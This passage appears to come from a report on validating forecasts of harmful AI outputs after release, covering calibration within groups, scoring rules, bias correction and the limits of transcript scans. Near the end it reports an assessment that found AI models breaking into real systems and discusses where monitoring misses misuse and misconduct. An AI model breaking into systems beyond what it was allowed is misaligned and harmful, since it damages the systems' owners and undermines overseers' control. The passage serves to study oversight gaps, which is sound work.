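Suppose the forecast is 10 harmful answers per 100,000, and the developer checks 800,000 answers in English and 200,000 in other languages. It should find about 80 harmful answers in English and 20 in other languages. If it finds 40 and 60, the total matches the forecast, but the rate in other languages is three times the forecast. Dawid's stricter calibration check requires agreement within such groups for the same reason. The developer has to choose the groups beforehand because some will look wrong by chance.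 With 20 independent groups and a 5% false alarm rate in each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%.

Williams and colleagues followed most of this procedure. They registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 on March 6, 2026, before its release. They then improved the simulation, registered new forecasts on April 20, and first looked at the outcomes the next day. They later found errors in the figures they were comparing their forecasts with. After the corrections, the simulation beat estimates from Challenging Prompts in six of nine categories, down from eight. Readers can see how much the corrections changed because the original forecasts were on record.

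They scored each forecast with a formula that is lower when the outcome is less surprising. For a forecast rate *p* and *K* cases among *N* answers, the score is

−(*K* ln *p* + (*N* − *K*) ln(1 − *p*)) / *N*

This rewards accurate forecasts, but it works poorly for rare misuse. Common categories dominate the average. For GPT-5.4, invented facts and false statements about tools affected the comparison far more than any kind of misuse. The formula also penalizes overestimates more than underestimates by the same factor. If there are 10 cases in 100,000 answers, a forecast of 20 gets a worse score than a forecast of 5, even though the forecast of 5 is the more dangerous mistake. A safety check should therefore also report each category's error separately.

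The last step is to revise the method. The simulation's harassment forecasts were too low by a factor of 1.8 for GPT-5.1 and 1.9 for GPT-5.2. Multiplying the next forecast by the average of these factors would have raised it from 36.5 to about 68 per 100,000, much closer to the actual 63.4. For non-violent wrongdoing, the earlier errors went in opposite directions, and the same correction would have made an accurate forecast worse. Each release tests the forecasting method only once, so it takes several releases to tell a consistent bias from chance.

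### Misuse that the check misses

A check after release compares the forecast with the misuse that the developer detects. Agreement shows that the simulation reproduces the rate the judge would detect in use, which may differ from the true rate. If the judge catches half of all harmful answers both before and after release, a forecast of 10 per 100,000 can match the detected rate while the true rate is 20 per 100,000. Williams and colleagues therefore describe their rates as outputs of fixed measurement procedures that may be imperfect.

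The study also left out temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attachments, access through other companies' software, and users who do not let OpenAI use their data. Someone planning a crime has a reason to use one of these options. Other misuse can't be detected from a single transcript, for example when a person splits a harmful task into innocent-looking questions and sends them from different accounts.

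Signals that reveal other failures may not reveal misuse. OpenAI looks for unknown problems in conversations where the user's mood gets worse, since these contain misaligned behaviour about twice as often. But a person who obtains harmful instructions has little reason to be upset.

The misconduct a company finds in its own models depends on which transcripts it searches. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of about 141,000 transcripts that found three break-ins to real systems. The scan had left out a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

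Finding all four known incidents again is encouraging but weak evidence that the scan would find unknown ones. A scan that catches only 47% of such incidents would still find all four about 5% of the time. This calculation also assumes that hidden incidents are as easy to detect as known ones, which is especially doubtful for misuse because people who misuse a model often try to avoid detection.
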